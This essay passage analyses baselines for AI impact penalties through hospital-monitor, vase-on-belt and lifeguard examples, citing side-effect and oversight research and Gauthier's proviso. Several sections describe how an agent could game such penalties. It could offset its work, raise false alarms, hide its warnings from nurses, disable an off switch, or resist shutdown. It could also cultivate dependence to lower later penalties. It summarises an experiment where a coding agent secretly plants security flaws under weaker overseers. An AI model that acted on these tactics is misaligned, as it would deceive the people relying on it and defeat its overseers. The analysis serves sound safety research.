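All three scores describe the same hospital on the same day. Moving the deployment date from month 0 to month 6 removes three patients' worth of lost capacity from the comparison, and moving it to month 12 removes three more. A stepwise baseline would give a score above +4, because in that baseline nobody tells the nurses that the alarms have stopped.

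The middle score requires the extra assumption that staff who lost the agent at month 6 would still be catching only 87 at month 12. They would probably recover some of their skill in those six months. If they recovered all of it, the score from month 6 would also be −2.

The announcement matters if the hospital starts cutting back before the agent is switched on. If unfilled posts had already lowered the switch-on baseline to 89, the agent would score −1 against that baseline but still −2 against the baseline from before the announcement.

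The gap between scores measured from early and late dates grows the longer the agent is used. If the number of patients the staff could catch without the agent kept falling by three every six months, it would reach 78 at month 24. An agent that still brought the total to 88 would then score +10 against being switched off that day, up from +4 a year earlier, without having improved. Even if the total slipped to 85, the score would rise to +7, while the score measured from month 0 would fall from −2 to −5. A manager who asked every year how the hospital would cope if the agent stopped that day would see growing benefits from an agent that was getting worse.

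### Choosing a date outside a simulation

An early date captures more of the reliance, but the longer the imagined world has to run, the harder it is to work out. In a simulation, the difficulty is mostly computing time. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces environments for testing side effects, simulates the idle world by copying the initial state and letting the copy run. Its environments are chaotic, so a single run shows only one of many possible outcomes. The paper therefore compares the distribution of outcomes in a sample of idle runs with the distribution in a sample of runs with the agent. This takes a lot of computation, and the paper recommends it mainly for the end of an episode (one complete run of a training task).

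Nobody can rerun the hospital without the agent, so we have to estimate what would have happened. Suppose each month of this imagined history adds an independent error of about one patient, in either direction. The typical error is √12, or about 3.5 patients, after twelve months and about seven after four years. With errors this large, the score from month 0 is −2, but the true score could easily be +2. The score from month 12 has hardly any error of this kind because its imagined history has only just begun.

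In training, the obvious date to measure from is the first step of each episode, but people's lives aren't divided into episodes. We could measure the effect of the driver who stays in her garage from this morning, from the day she took her job or from the day she passed her driving test. If she had never learned to drive, she might live beside a railway station and somebody else might have her job. The same problem arises with a machine that runs for years and gets monthly updates, since either its first day or its latest update could count as the start.

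In a baseline without any drivers, the roads are always empty, so ordinary traffic counts as a constant loss, which seems a poor description of how traffic affects people. This baseline also combines two dates. The motorway exists because millions of people have been driving for decades, so a world that had lacked drivers for that long wouldn't have one.

These are good objections, but it isn't clear that any other baseline avoids them. The obvious alternative is to measure impact against the world people expected, so that ordinary traffic has no impact because everybody expected it. But that world is also imaginary, and somebody still has to work out how the morning would have gone if it had matched those expectations. Expectations are also hard to collect, and one person can hold several at once. For example, a commuter may be surprised when another car swerves but also feel that she should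 have predicted it from the way the car was moving.

Such vagueness does little harm when explaining why some events feel important to people, but it is a serious defect in a penalty, which a program has to calculate. There may be no natural baseline. In training, the start of the episode is still a reasonable choice, but outside training somebody has to pick a date and justify the choice.

### Restarting the baseline after each reward

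A designer could also move the date forward from time to time. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, proposed doing so whenever the agent receives a reward for its task. (Vika is the name under which Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the paper with the sushi belt, posts online.)

The proposal is a compromise between a fixed date and one that moves at every step. With a fixed date, an agent can reduce its penalty by offsetting, which means undoing its own finished work. Naiff and Goel point out that if an agent did something drastic before it had any reason to limit its impact, it would also try to reverse its earlier actions as far as possible, whatever harm the reversal did. If the date moves at every step, however, the agent has no reason to repair anything it did earlier.

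In Vika's example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline that starts at deployment, so the robot can bring the world closer to that baseline by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. If the baseline restarts when the robot earns the reward, the vase is already off the belt in both worlds, and putting it back no longer brings the world closer to the baseline.

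Vika preferred to change the reward so that the agent receives it for every moment the vase is intact. The restart is for cases where this isn't feasible, and it works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Designers often add small "shaping" rewards for progress to speed up learning, and each of these would trigger a restart too soon. After a restart, the imagined world continues with an idle agent. An early summary of the proposal used the rewarded state as the baseline. Vika corrected it, because comparing against a frozen state would penalize the agent for changes that other people made.

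How much accumulated reliance a single comparison covers depends on how often the agent is rewarded. If the hospital's agent receives a reward for every patient caught, about 88 a year, the date moves roughly every four days. The staff lose six patients' worth of capacity over the year, so each comparison covers a loss of at most about 0.07 patients. If the agent receives one reward a year, the comparison at month twelve covers the full loss of six.

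Vika wanted each restart to include inaction rollouts, which are simulations of the future with an idle agent. The designer runs one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, then compares the results. This can reveal a loss of skill hidden by the agent's own work. With one reward a year, the rollout from the actual hospital gives 84 patients and the rollout from the baseline gives 90, so the penalty reflects the difference of six. With a restart every four days, each pair of rollouts differs by 0.07, and 88 such differences also add up to six. But a simulator accurate only to the nearest whole patient would round each difference to zero, so the penalty for a year of lost skill would also be zero.

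Each restart also makes the earlier loss part of the reference world. If the agent then organised training that brought the staff from 84 back to 90, a deviation measure that records only the size of a change would penalise the agent for the improvement.

In the discussion of the essay, Vika compared the "doing nothing" baseline to a world in which nobody deploys the agent. If someone dies in that world, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. The analogy is reasonable for a baseline that begins when the agent is switched on, provided nobody relies on it yet. It fails after a restart at month twelve, because the imagined world then begins with nurses who have worked alongside the agent for a year. In that world, they would miss some patients they would have caught if the hospital had never bought the agent.

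Keeping a fixed date also makes the baseline depend on how much time has passed since deployment, so two hospitals in identical condition can have different baselines because one deployed its agent earlier. This is a technical problem because standard learning methods work best when the current state contains everything relevant. Vika suggested calculating a single penalty at the outset by simulating the agent's whole plan and a period of inaction, then comparing the outcomes. This would penalize the agent for a predicted loss of skill before it happened. But the designer would need to predict the results of everything the agent might do, which is much harder than predicting what happens when it does nothing.

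An impact penalty can set an agent against its own later choices, for example by leading it to disable some of its controls now to avoid a penalty later. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces this problem to penalties that depend on the best the agent could achieve in each state, not to a moving date. The agent can lower such a penalty by limiting its own options. Without that dependence, a penalty is more or less consistent over time, even if the baseline restarts at every step.

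### Now, later or never

The never-deployed baseline assumes that the agent stays away for good, but often the real alternative is to start it later. Suppose the hospital's agent brings the total to 88 patients in 100 with its present software, and the supplier will have a better version in six months, which brings it to 96. The better version arrives on the same day whether or not the hospital is already using the old one. Over two years, 200 patients deteriorate. Leaving aside any loss of skill beyond what these totals include, the staff and the agent catch the following numbers:

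| Decision | First six months | Next eighteen months | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start now | 44 | 144 | 188 |
| Start in six months | 45 | 144 | 189 |
| Never start | 45 | 135 | 180 |

Starting now saves eight patients compared with never starting, but waiting would save nine. A manager who compared starting now only with never starting would conclude that the early start was a good decision and miss that waiting was better.

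*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* doesn't include the option of delaying deployment, so an agent can count as beneficial even if waiting would have been better still. The formalism could easily represent a six-month delay by using P∅ for the first six months and the agent's own matrices afterwards. A longer delay would bring the baseline closer to never deploying the agent.

A delay can change how the hospital operates before deployment, because people know that the agent is coming. If the hospital left posts vacant during the wait and its staff caught 88 patients in 100 instead of 90, they would catch 44 in the first six months, and waiting would have no advantage. The managers could also use the time to arrange regular shifts without the agent, which would limit the later loss of skill. The date of the comparison also matters, because the hospital performs equally well in the second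 year whether it started early or late. An audit of that year alone would miss the patient lost through the early start.

### Records from before language models

When nobody can simulate the world without an agent, analysts often use records from before it arrived. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a way to estimate how much large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, increase risk in areas such as cybercrime. They first estimate the risk without LLMs, relying heavily on base rates, or how often events have happened in the past. Experts then estimate how LLMs of a given ability would change the figures.

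*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Both papers appeared in December 2025.

The cyber paper describes its baseline as a world where attackers either have no AI or get negligible help from it. The baseline numbers come largely from the previous two or three years, so they describe a past state of the world rather than today's world with AI never deployed. If the experts have today's networks in mind when they estimate the risk with LLMs, the difference between the baseline and their estimate will include the effects of every change in the networks since then.

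Some attacks have no precedent. The cyber paper's example is an inexperienced hacker who attacks the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The paper measures the growth in attacks as the number with AI divided by the number without it. If nobody has tried this attack, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so calculating the growth would mean dividing by zero. The experts would have to propose an absolute number instead, with no past attacks to base it on.

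According to the methodology paper, the calculation of added risk works somewhat differently for loss of control, because these scenarios have no baseline. One could equally say that the baseline is zero, since people can't lose control of an AI that doesn't exist, and the whole risk is therefore an effect of having such systems. A zero baseline suits a comparison with a world that has none of them. But a company deciding whether to start one more system, when its competitors already run similar ones, needs to know how likely a loss of control would be if it left its own system off. That probability isn't zero, and the company can't estimate it from records that predate such systems.

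Historical records must come from before attackers made much use of AI, yet be recent enough to describe present conditions. Meeting both requirements gets harder as time passes. Murray and colleagues warn in the cyber paper that sources more than a year old may already be out of date. Ransom payments vary wildly from year to year, and methods change. The Cl0p group, for example, used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them.

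On the first point, they argue that most of their data predate widespread use of AI by attackers. They note that GPT-4o solved only five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench (12.5 per cent) in May 2024, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only two of the 40 tasks in BountyBench (5 per cent), a set of real software vulnerabilities, in February 2025. But the baseline is supposed to be a world whose AI fails even the easiest task used in the estimates, so the newest records may already include a little help from AI.

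Once attackers have had useful AI for more than about a year, no record can meet both requirements. Murray and colleagues accept that their models will need constant updating, but new data would bring attackers' existing use of AI into the baseline, just as moving the hospital's date to month twelve brings in a year of lost skill. A baseline rebuilt from 2026 records would show how much risk the next model adds, but leave out the risk added by earlier models.

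The checks in the two papers don't resolve this. The researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities they gave one expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is evidence that a reviewer can spot a planted error, but a figure that was right two years ago is harder to spot. The methodology paper also suggests reviewing any model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage over the baseline without LLMs if no effect appears in year-over-year figures. But last year's attackers had LLMs too, so those figures may show only part of the rise. If the rise were spread evenly over three years, damage would multiply by about 2.2 each year, which could be hard to distinguish from the usual swings in ransom payments. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that LLM capabilities and threat data are changing together, which makes it difficult to say what caused what.

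An analyst could instead keep the old records and adjust them for changes that have little to do with AI, such as the number of businesses online or the quality of their backups. If attacks of one kind cost $100 million in the last year before attackers used AI and cost $150 million now, the simple difference is $50 million. But if better backups alone would have reduced the cost to $70 million, AI has added $80 million. The $70 million is an estimate, because nobody has observed the present without AI, and it becomes less reliable with each year since the last record without AI.

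## What behaviour does each baseline reward or penalise?

The baseline affects only the score in an audit, but in an impact penalty it also affects what the agent does, because training favours behaviour that keeps the penalty small. So if the world without the agent would differ from the world with the agent inactive, the choice of baseline can change how the agent behaves.

### Counting lost options

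The incentives are easiest to derive with relative reachability, the measure of lost possibilities that Krakovna and colleagues tested on the box and the sushi. It starts from how easily the agent can get from one state, x, to another, y:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps it takes to arrive, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over all the policies the agent could follow. If γ is 1, the length of the trip doesn't matter, and R is the best possible chance of ever arriving. If γ is 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99 and a state 51 steps away scores about 0.60. The deviation measure is then the average loss over all the states s, where |S| is the number of states:

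d(actual; baseline) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The penalty counts only losses. If a state is available in the actual world but not in the baseline, the term for that state is zero, so a gain can't make up for a loss elsewhere.

For example, suppose a hospital ward has ten possible states and γ is 1. The hospital broke up its old night team on the day it switched on a monitoring agent, before the agent had done anything, and nobody can put the team back together. States 6 to 8 need that team. State 9 needs a record of last year's vital signs, which only a working agent would have made.

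| States | Agent never deployed | Agent idle | Actual world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |
| 6 to 8 | Reachable | Unreachable | Unreachable |
| 9 | Unreachable | Unreachable | Reachable |
| 10 | Unreachable | Unreachable | Unreachable |

The loss is 0.3 against the absence baseline, because three of the ten states are missing, and 0 against the inaction baseline, because none are. A measure that counted gains as well as losses would give 0.4 and 0.1.

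Krakovna and colleagues define R by what the agent can do, but a world without the agent has no agent whose options can be counted, so the table counts what the hospital's staff could reach. The choice of whose options to count also matters for the idle-agent baseline. If nurses forget how to spot a deteriorating patient, the agent's own options may not shrink at all, because it can still spot the patient itself. In the discussion of Vika's essay, one reader made the similar point that a related measure would never count vases that break on the other side of the planet.

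### Paying for dependence

The agent in the example has a penalty of 0.3 from its first day when measured against the never-deployed baseline, and doing nothing won't reduce it. The loss in this example is permanent. More often, people could recover some of what they have given up, and the agent can then lower its penalty by helping them do so, which would please most designers. For example, it could ask the hospital to keep two nurses on the night shift, or announce nights on which it will stay silent so that they get some practice.

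They would be less pleased with some of the cheaper methods. People lean most on a checker they have found reliable, so the agent could raise false alarms to keep the nurses alert. It could also hide. Nurses who don't know about the agent will make their usual rounds, so an agent that passed off its warnings as coming from an old bedside monitor would keep the ward closer to a world without it. Adding the nurses' beliefs to the state makes hiding more attractive, because in the never-deployed world nobody believes that an agent is at work. The undetectability measure rewards hiding directly, whereas here it would be a by-product. Lindner and colleagues come close to the idea when they describe an agent that undoes its earlier work as one that "covers up its tracks". (All of this follows from the formula. Whether a trained agent would find these tricks is a separate matter.)

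An absence baseline can also give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. In the hospital that had used its agent for a year, staff and agent together caught 88 patients in 100. The staff alone would have caught 84, and a hospital that had never had the agent would have caught 90. If the penalty is the distance from 90 and still applies after a shutdown, the agent loses two points by running and six by letting somebody switch it off.

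The idle-agent baseline doesn't penalise dependence that comes from the agent's presence alone, so the agent has no reason to reduce it. But it can penalise dependence that comes from the agent's good service. Suppose that in the idle world, where the alarms have never worked, the nurses noticed within a month and went back to their rounds. A year later they could catch 90 patients unaided, compared with 84 in the hospital where the agent worked well. A penalty based on what the staff could do unaided would count that difference of six against the agent. If the nurses in the idle world never noticed, they would get out of practice too, and much of this penalty would disappear.

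The stepwise inaction baseline penalises the agent for, at most, the dependence that its latest action adds. The penalty leaves out even that unless it includes inaction rollouts, because one more correct alarm has no visible effect on the nurses' skill that night.

| Baseline | Dependence from presence alone | Dependence from good service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never-deployed | Costs the agent | Costs the agent |
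| Idle-agent | Free | Costs the agent if people would have noticed its idleness |
| Stepwise inaction | Free | Each increase costs the agent once, and only with rollouts |

The choice of baseline affects whether the agent is penalised once or repeatedly for a permanent change. Suppose the agent persuades the hospital to scrap its old monitors, which permanently removes three out of ten options. The stepwise baseline with rollouts gives a penalty of 0.3 once, while the idle-agent baseline gives 0.3 at every step, or about 110 over a year of nightly steps. A penalty weight that would deter the agent under the idle-agent baseline would have little effect under the stepwise baseline.

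The agent may even gain from the sale. Once the monitors are gone, a night on which the agent does nothing goes badly, and that bad night becomes the baseline for its later actions. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent driving a car on a winding road with a cup of coffee inside. At almost any moment, doing nothing would crash the car and spill the coffee, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to keep the cup upright. An agent that makes people depend on it is in a similar position, and it gains if its later penalties fall by more than the one-time penalty for creating the dependence. The other two baselines don't have this weakness, because nothing the agent does after deployment can change them.

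### The vase that goes back on the belt

Fixed baselines have their own weakness, offsetting, as when the robot rescues the vase and then puts it back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid where the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and the episode lasts 20 steps.

Because the vase breaks in the idle world, the agent loses points at every step where the vase is intact. Suppose the penalty is two points a step. If the agent lifts the vase off at step 2 and leaves it there, it is penalised for 18 steps and finishes with 14 points. If it puts the vase straight back, the world differs from the baseline for only four steps, so the agent finishes with 42 points, but the vase breaks.

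Because of the discount factor, a measure of lost options can penalise an intact vase even though a broken one rules out more options. In the baseline the vase is already broken, while from the actual state it takes several steps to reach a broken vase. If γ is below 1, that delay counts as a small loss. If γ is 1, the delay adds no penalty, so the agent has no penalty to avoid by undoing the rescue.

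The stepwise baseline removes the incentive in another way, by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. After the rescue, the vase is safely on the floor and would stay there if the agent did nothing, so leaving it there adds no penalty. The agent is penalised for moving the vase only once, when it earns the reward.

### Four small grids

Offsetting is one of four bad behaviours that Krakovna and colleagues tested for in the revised version of their 2018 paper. The others are taking the sushi off the belt, pushing the box into a corner, and disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. In each grid, an agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. A perfect simulator calculated what would happen if the agent did nothing.

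The experimenters combined three baselines with three deviation measures. The measures were relative reachability; unreachability, which reflects only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state; and attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could pursue each of a set of arbitrary goals. They ran versions with and without discounting, and versions that counted either only losses or all changes. For each combination they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 is the behaviour the designer wants and 0 is the bad behaviour.

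This is when an agent with a relative reachability penalty behaved badly:

| Bad behaviour | Starting-state baseline | Idle-agent baseline | Stepwise baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the sushi off the belt | Yes | No | No |
| Puts the vase back on the belt | No | Yes, except without discounting and counting only losses | No |
| Pushes the box into a corner | No | No | No |
| Disables the off switch | No | Yes, if only losses count | Not tested |

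Attainable utility gave much the same pattern. Unreachability failed on the box with every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction is irreversible and the measure gives every irreversible change the maximum penalty. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on the vase and 0.8 on the sushi, so the penalty caused almost all of the bad behaviour in those two grids.

Disabling the off switch gives the agent more options. A measure that counts only losses ignores this gain, which is probably why it didn't stop the agent from disabling the switch. Counting every change did stop the agent, but it also penalises improvements, and in the vase grid it led to offsetting even without discounting.

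Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weights using a score of the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. The failures are therefore convincing, because those penalties failed at every weight they tried. The successes are weaker evidence, because a designer working outside a gridworld has no such score to tune against; if she had one, she would use it as the reward.

With the idle-agent baseline, relative reachability passed the vase test only when it used no discounting and counted only losses. This is a problem for anyone worried about dependence, because without discounting, a loss that people can eventually repair counts as no loss. Suppose the hospital could rebuild its night team in a year. States 6 to 8 would then still be reachable, and the loss of 0.3 would fall to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 per week, and those states 51 weeks away instead of one, the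 loss would be about 0.12. So discounting makes the penalty sensitive to a year of lost skill, but with this baseline it also makes the robot break the vase.

Nobody in the four grids responds to the agent's presence, so the experiments can't show whether a penalty measured against the agent's absence leads it to hide or to keep alternatives open. They also can't show how either kind of inaction baseline handles dependence, or that idleness is a good substitute for absence.

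It would not take much to separate them. Put a bystander next to the conveyor belt who would lift the vase off if there were no robot, but who leaves it to the robot when one is there. Without the robot the vase survives, and with an idle robot it breaks. A measure that counts any difference in the vase then gives opposite instructions:

| What the robot does | What happens to the vase | Final state, against absence | Final state, against idleness |
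| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Breaks | Penalty | No penalty |
| Takes it off and leaves it | Survives | No penalty | Penalty |
| Takes it off and puts it back | Breaks | Penalty | No penalty |

Here the absence baseline removes the robot's reason to offset, because somebody else would have saved the vase if the robot had been absent. In the original grid, nobody else would have saved it, so the robot has as much reason to put the vase back under the absence baseline as under the inaction baseline.

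### When undoing is a good idea

Vika argued in 2020 that agents often ought to undo what they have done, even though offsetting looks like a defect in the vase example. In her first example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and should then close it. The stepwise baseline gives it no reason to, because once the door is open, doing nothing would leave it open. Rollouts don't help, as Lindner and colleagues explain. If wind through the open door is going to knock over a vase, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel any of that penalty.

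In her other example, a car sets off along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts that it will hit the pedestrian if the agent then does nothing, so the agent receives the penalty for the collision immediately, whether or not the collision happens. A moment later, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while braking departs from the default and would probably be penalised. Under the idle-agent baseline, the car never set off and the pedestrian is safe, so braking brings the world closer to the baseline.

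Vika argues that whether the robot should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Saving the vase was the purpose of the task, so the robot should leave it where it is. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the robot should close it again. She proposed allowing all offsetting and using the task reward to protect the task's results, for example by rewarding the robot for every moment the vase is intact.

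Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to preventing offsetting by rewarding the finished task. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore the damage that comes with finishing. Second, many tasks have no finished state, since the agent earns its reward bit by bit. Third, an agent that is rewarded for as long as the vase stands has a reason to avoid being switched off. They regard offsetting as unsolved and call for a new baseline. The second objection seems the most serious for agents people come to rely on, such as a hospital monitor, whose task never finishes.

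Naiff and Goel (2023) accept that an agent should close the door, and think some incentive for short-term offsetting may be useful. They worry about reversing old changes, because other people may have made decisions because of a change, and undoing it years later could harm them badly.

Suppose a dispatching program moved a county's night ambulance from one village to another three years ago, and a care home has since opened next to the new station. If the program had never been deployed, or had stayed idle, the ambulance would still be in the first village. If the penalty tracks where ambulances are but not why people live where they do, the program can reduce it by moving the ambulance back, and the care home would lose the service it was built to be near. Knowing how to manage without the program would not help the residents, because they rely on the ambulance's new location rather than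 on the program itself.

A richer deviation measure would help because it would also count the care home's difficulties. But they might not count for enough, because the care home doesn't exist in the baseline either. The stepwise baseline avoids the problem because it starts from the ambulance's present position. But an agent using it would also leave the ambulance there if the move had been a mistake that nobody had yet adapted to.

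Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a fixed window and compares its whole plan with doing nothing for the same period. If the window is an hour, the agent has a reason to close the door but none to reverse a three-year-old decision. However, the comparison leaves out effects that appear after the window ends, such as lost skill, which takes months to appear. A window long enough to include it would also give other people time to start planning around what the agent had done.

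### What recent penalties compare with

A recent paper, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, uses the stepwise version of the no-op baseline, partly because it penalises each action only once and partly because it doesn't penalise doing nothing. The penalty is how much worse the agent could do after an action than after a no-op, averaged over many random imagined goals.

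The experiments show what can happen when inaction carries no penalty. The agent has to cross a grid that contains large water vats, and in some versions a person is trapped in one of them. In the simplest of these, an agent with only the task reward and the side-effects penalty left 99.7 per cent of the vats whole and rescued 0.3 per cent of the people. The penalty covered smashing a vat, which is a change, but not leaving somebody inside it. With an added reward for improving the other person's situation, the agent rescued 99.8 per cent. A comparison with the agent's absence would have given the same result here, because the person in the vat never moves and so can't respond to the agent's presence, for instance by deciding not to shout for help.

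*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, replaces the no-op with a reference action that the designer chooses for each state. Several weaker AI systems, the overseers, score every action the agent is considering, and the penalty adds up how far their scores differ from their scores for the reference action:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀(s))|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀(s) is the reference action in state s. The reference action can be to do nothing. In a grid with wildlife, it is to stay put. In text adventures, which offer no way to do nothing, it is the move with the fewest ethical violations.

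The largest test used 300 real software issues. A coding agent wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. The reference action was to submit the patch from the shortest attempt. Always submitting that patch solved 12 per cent of the issues and let no flaws through, while always submitting the most thorough patch solved 29 per cent and let flaws through in 55 per cent. When the penalty's weight was set to target a 5 per cent flaw rate, the system had a flaw rate of 5.0 per cent and solved 14.3 per cent of the issues.

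A reference action of this kind addresses the winding-road problem, because the designer can choose "follow the lane" instead of "let go of the wheel". The choice of reference also seems to matter little, since four ways of picking the reference patch gave flaw rates between 9.8 and 11.1 per cent when the target was 10. But all four picked from patches the agent had written. The baseline for absence would instead be what would have happened to the issue if no agent had worked on it, and in a real software project a maintainer might have fixed it.

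The method also assumes that the reference action never causes a loss. That is reasonable when the reference action is a short, honest patch. It would be false for a hospital monitor whose reference action was silence, if the nurses had come to rely on the monitor and stopped making rounds. The designer would have to pick a different reference action, such as "raise the alarm when in doubt". That default would be safe for a ward that depends on the monitor, but the penalty would still not discourage the dependence.

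*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses its no-agent matrix only to judge performance, but a designer could use it to build a penalty that measures impact against the agent's absence. She would need to know how people would have managed without the agent, and to check that the agent was preserving their ability to manage without it rather than hiding from them.

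## Do moral theory and law judge harm against absence or inaction?

Philosophers and judges had to choose a baseline for harm long before anybody designed an impact penalty. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, chose absence. He wanted to derive moral rules from a bargain between rational, self-interested people. The result of a bargain depends on what people bring to it, so somebody who had robbed the others beforehand would get better terms. Gauthier therefore required that nobody bring gains from taking advantage of someone else. He adapted this requirement, which he called the proviso, from John Locke's condition that anyone who acquires something from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

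Gauthier's proviso forbids people from bettering their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. To decide whether I have worsened your situation, Gauthier compares it with "the outcome that you would expect in my absence", so I have worsened it if you would have been better off without me. Likewise, I have gained from you if I prefer what I got to what I would have got in your absence.

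Both conditions have to hold before I break the proviso. In one of Gauthier's examples, two people fish in the same river, and the one upstream dumps waste that kills fish downstream. The downstream fisherman would be better off without the polluter, but the polluter gains nothing from having somebody downstream, so he hasn't broken the proviso. Hubin and Lambeth explain in *Providing for Rights* (1988) that Gauthier was trying to define taking advantage of people, which is narrower than harming them, though many readers would take the example to show that the proviso is too weak.

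### The river and the beach

*Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) treats the distinction between worsening someone's situation and failing to better it as essential to the proviso. If I push you into a river, I worsen your situation, because without me you would be dry. If you fell in by yourself and I walk past, I fail to better your situation but don't worsen it, because without me you would be drowning anyway.

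The inaction baseline gives the same two answers. If I had stood still on the bank, you would be dry in one case and drowning in the other. Nobody in the example went near the river because of me, so the outcome in each case is the same whether I am absent or do nothing.

The choice between absence and inaction matters on a beach with a lifeguard. Suppose a council employs a lifeguard who sits in his chair reading all day, and a cautious swimmer and a bold one get into trouble beyond a sandbar. The cautious swimmer went out that far only because she saw him in the chair, while the bold one would have gone out whether or not anybody was watching.

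| | Cautious swimmer | Bold swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifeguard absent since the morning | Stays in the shallows and lives | Drowns |
| Lifeguard present and idle | Drowns | Drowns |
| Lifeguard present and doing his job | Lives | Lives |

The bold swimmer is in the same position as the person who fell into the river, and neither baseline counts the death against the lifeguard. But the baselines give different results for the cautious swimmer. She would have lived if the lifeguard had been absent, so he has harmed her by that baseline. He has made no difference to her compared with his inaction, because he did nothing. An agent that never acts always has zero impact against the idle-agent baseline, however many people went into deep water because it was there.

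It is less clear whether the lifeguard has broken the proviso, because that also requires him to have gained from her. Without any swimmers, the council wouldn't employ him, so he gains from them as a group. But if she alone had stayed at home, he would have earned the same wage. On that reading he is like the polluter, who made somebody worse off without taking advantage of him. Only the requirement that someone be made worse off is relevant to the choice of baseline.

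### How long was he away?

Hubin and Lambeth point out that it is unclear how long an absence we should imagine. If we imagine that a person never existed, parents can treat their children very badly without making them worse off, because the children wouldn't exist without their parents. If we imagine the person absent only for the moment, the test rules out too much. Suppose two people who have often helped each other compete for an object. The loser would have got it if the winner had been elsewhere just then, and the winner may be better off for having beaten somebody. If so, the winner would break the proviso simply by winning.

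In the lifeguard example, the verdict about the cautious swimmer depends on how long we imagine the lifeguard was absent. If he had been away since the morning, she would have seen an empty chair and stayed in the shallows. If he had vanished a minute before she got into trouble, she would already have been beyond the sandbar and would have drowned, so a short absence gives the same verdict as inaction. If he had never been born, the council would probably have hired somebody else, who might have saved both swimmers.

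Comparisons with very long absences are also open to doubt. Lehning reports that the philosopher John Rawls didn't want to estimate how much better off people are than they would have been if they had never belonged to their society. The cautious swimmer, for example, might never have learned to swim in a country without lifeguards, lessons or seaside towns, and it is hard to say what she would have wanted to do that afternoon instead.

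Comparing the lifeguard with his absence can also make him look better than he is, depending on who would have taken his place. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a cruel slave owner whose only neighbour is crueller still and would own all the slaves if the first man weren't there. The slaves are better off than they would be in his absence, so by Gauthier's test he hasn't worsened their situation, although slavery is a standard example of what the proviso should rule out. Similarly, if the other applicant for the lifeguard's job would also have read all day, the cautious swimmer would have drowned without him too. Hubin and Lambeth don't try to solve this problem, which they note other theories share. A substitute AI creates the same problem for an impact penalty.

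They also argue that the proviso forbids things people have every right to do. A bounty hunter who catches a fugitive nobody else would have found earns a fee, and leaves the fugitive worse off than he would have been in the hunter's absence. A lifeguard who gets a bonus for catching a thief on the beach would break the proviso in the same way. One could restrict the proviso to situations in which nobody has done anything wrong yet, and Hubin and Lambeth assume that Gauthier intended this. But some innocent cases remain. Two farmers share a valley, and each would most like to be the better of two farmers, would next prefer to be alone, and would least like to be the worse of two. The better farmer breaks the proviso just by farming well. (A swimmer who hates to be outswum could make the same complaint about the lifeguard.)

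Absence can still be the right baseline for measuring what difference somebody made, even though not every such difference is a wrong. The fugitive is worse off because of the bounty hunter, and the worse farmer would be happier alone.

Hubin and Lambeth also object to an exception that Gauthier allows. People may worsen someone else's situation if this is necessary to avoid worsening their own, and Gauthier sets no limit on how much harm they may do to avoid a small loss. Suppose rescuing the cautious swimmer would leave the lifeguard cold and without his watch. He would then be slightly worse off than if she had never come to the beach, so the exception seems to let him leave her in the water. Hubin and Lambeth would require some proportion between the two losses, so he would have to rescue her.

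### Never having met and failing to agree

Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, agrees with Gauthier that it would be irrational to comply with a division of benefits that leaves you worse off, but disagrees about the baseline. Gauthier compares the division with the negotiators never having met, while Viminitz compares it with what would happen if they didn't agree. Viminitz adds that the distinction is often "a matter of life and death".

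Failing to reach a deal with someone can leave a person worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose a lifeguard works for himself and charges for rescues, and a cautious swimmer has savings of $50,000. If they discuss his fee on the sand and can't agree, she stays in the shallows, just as she would have if they had never met. But suppose he first mentions his price, $40,000, when she is already in trouble beyond the sandbar. If they agree, she lives and keeps $10,000, and if they don't, she drowns. If they had never met, she would be alive in the shallows with all her savings.

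The bargain therefore costs her $40,000 by Gauthier's comparison and saves her life by Viminitz's. Viminitz's comparison better explains why she will pay, because by then it is too late for her never to have met the lifeguard. But the price still looks like extortion, which Gauthier's comparison better explains, since she is in danger only because the lifeguard was there. The bold swimmer would have been in danger anyway, so the rescue is well worth $40,000 by either comparison.

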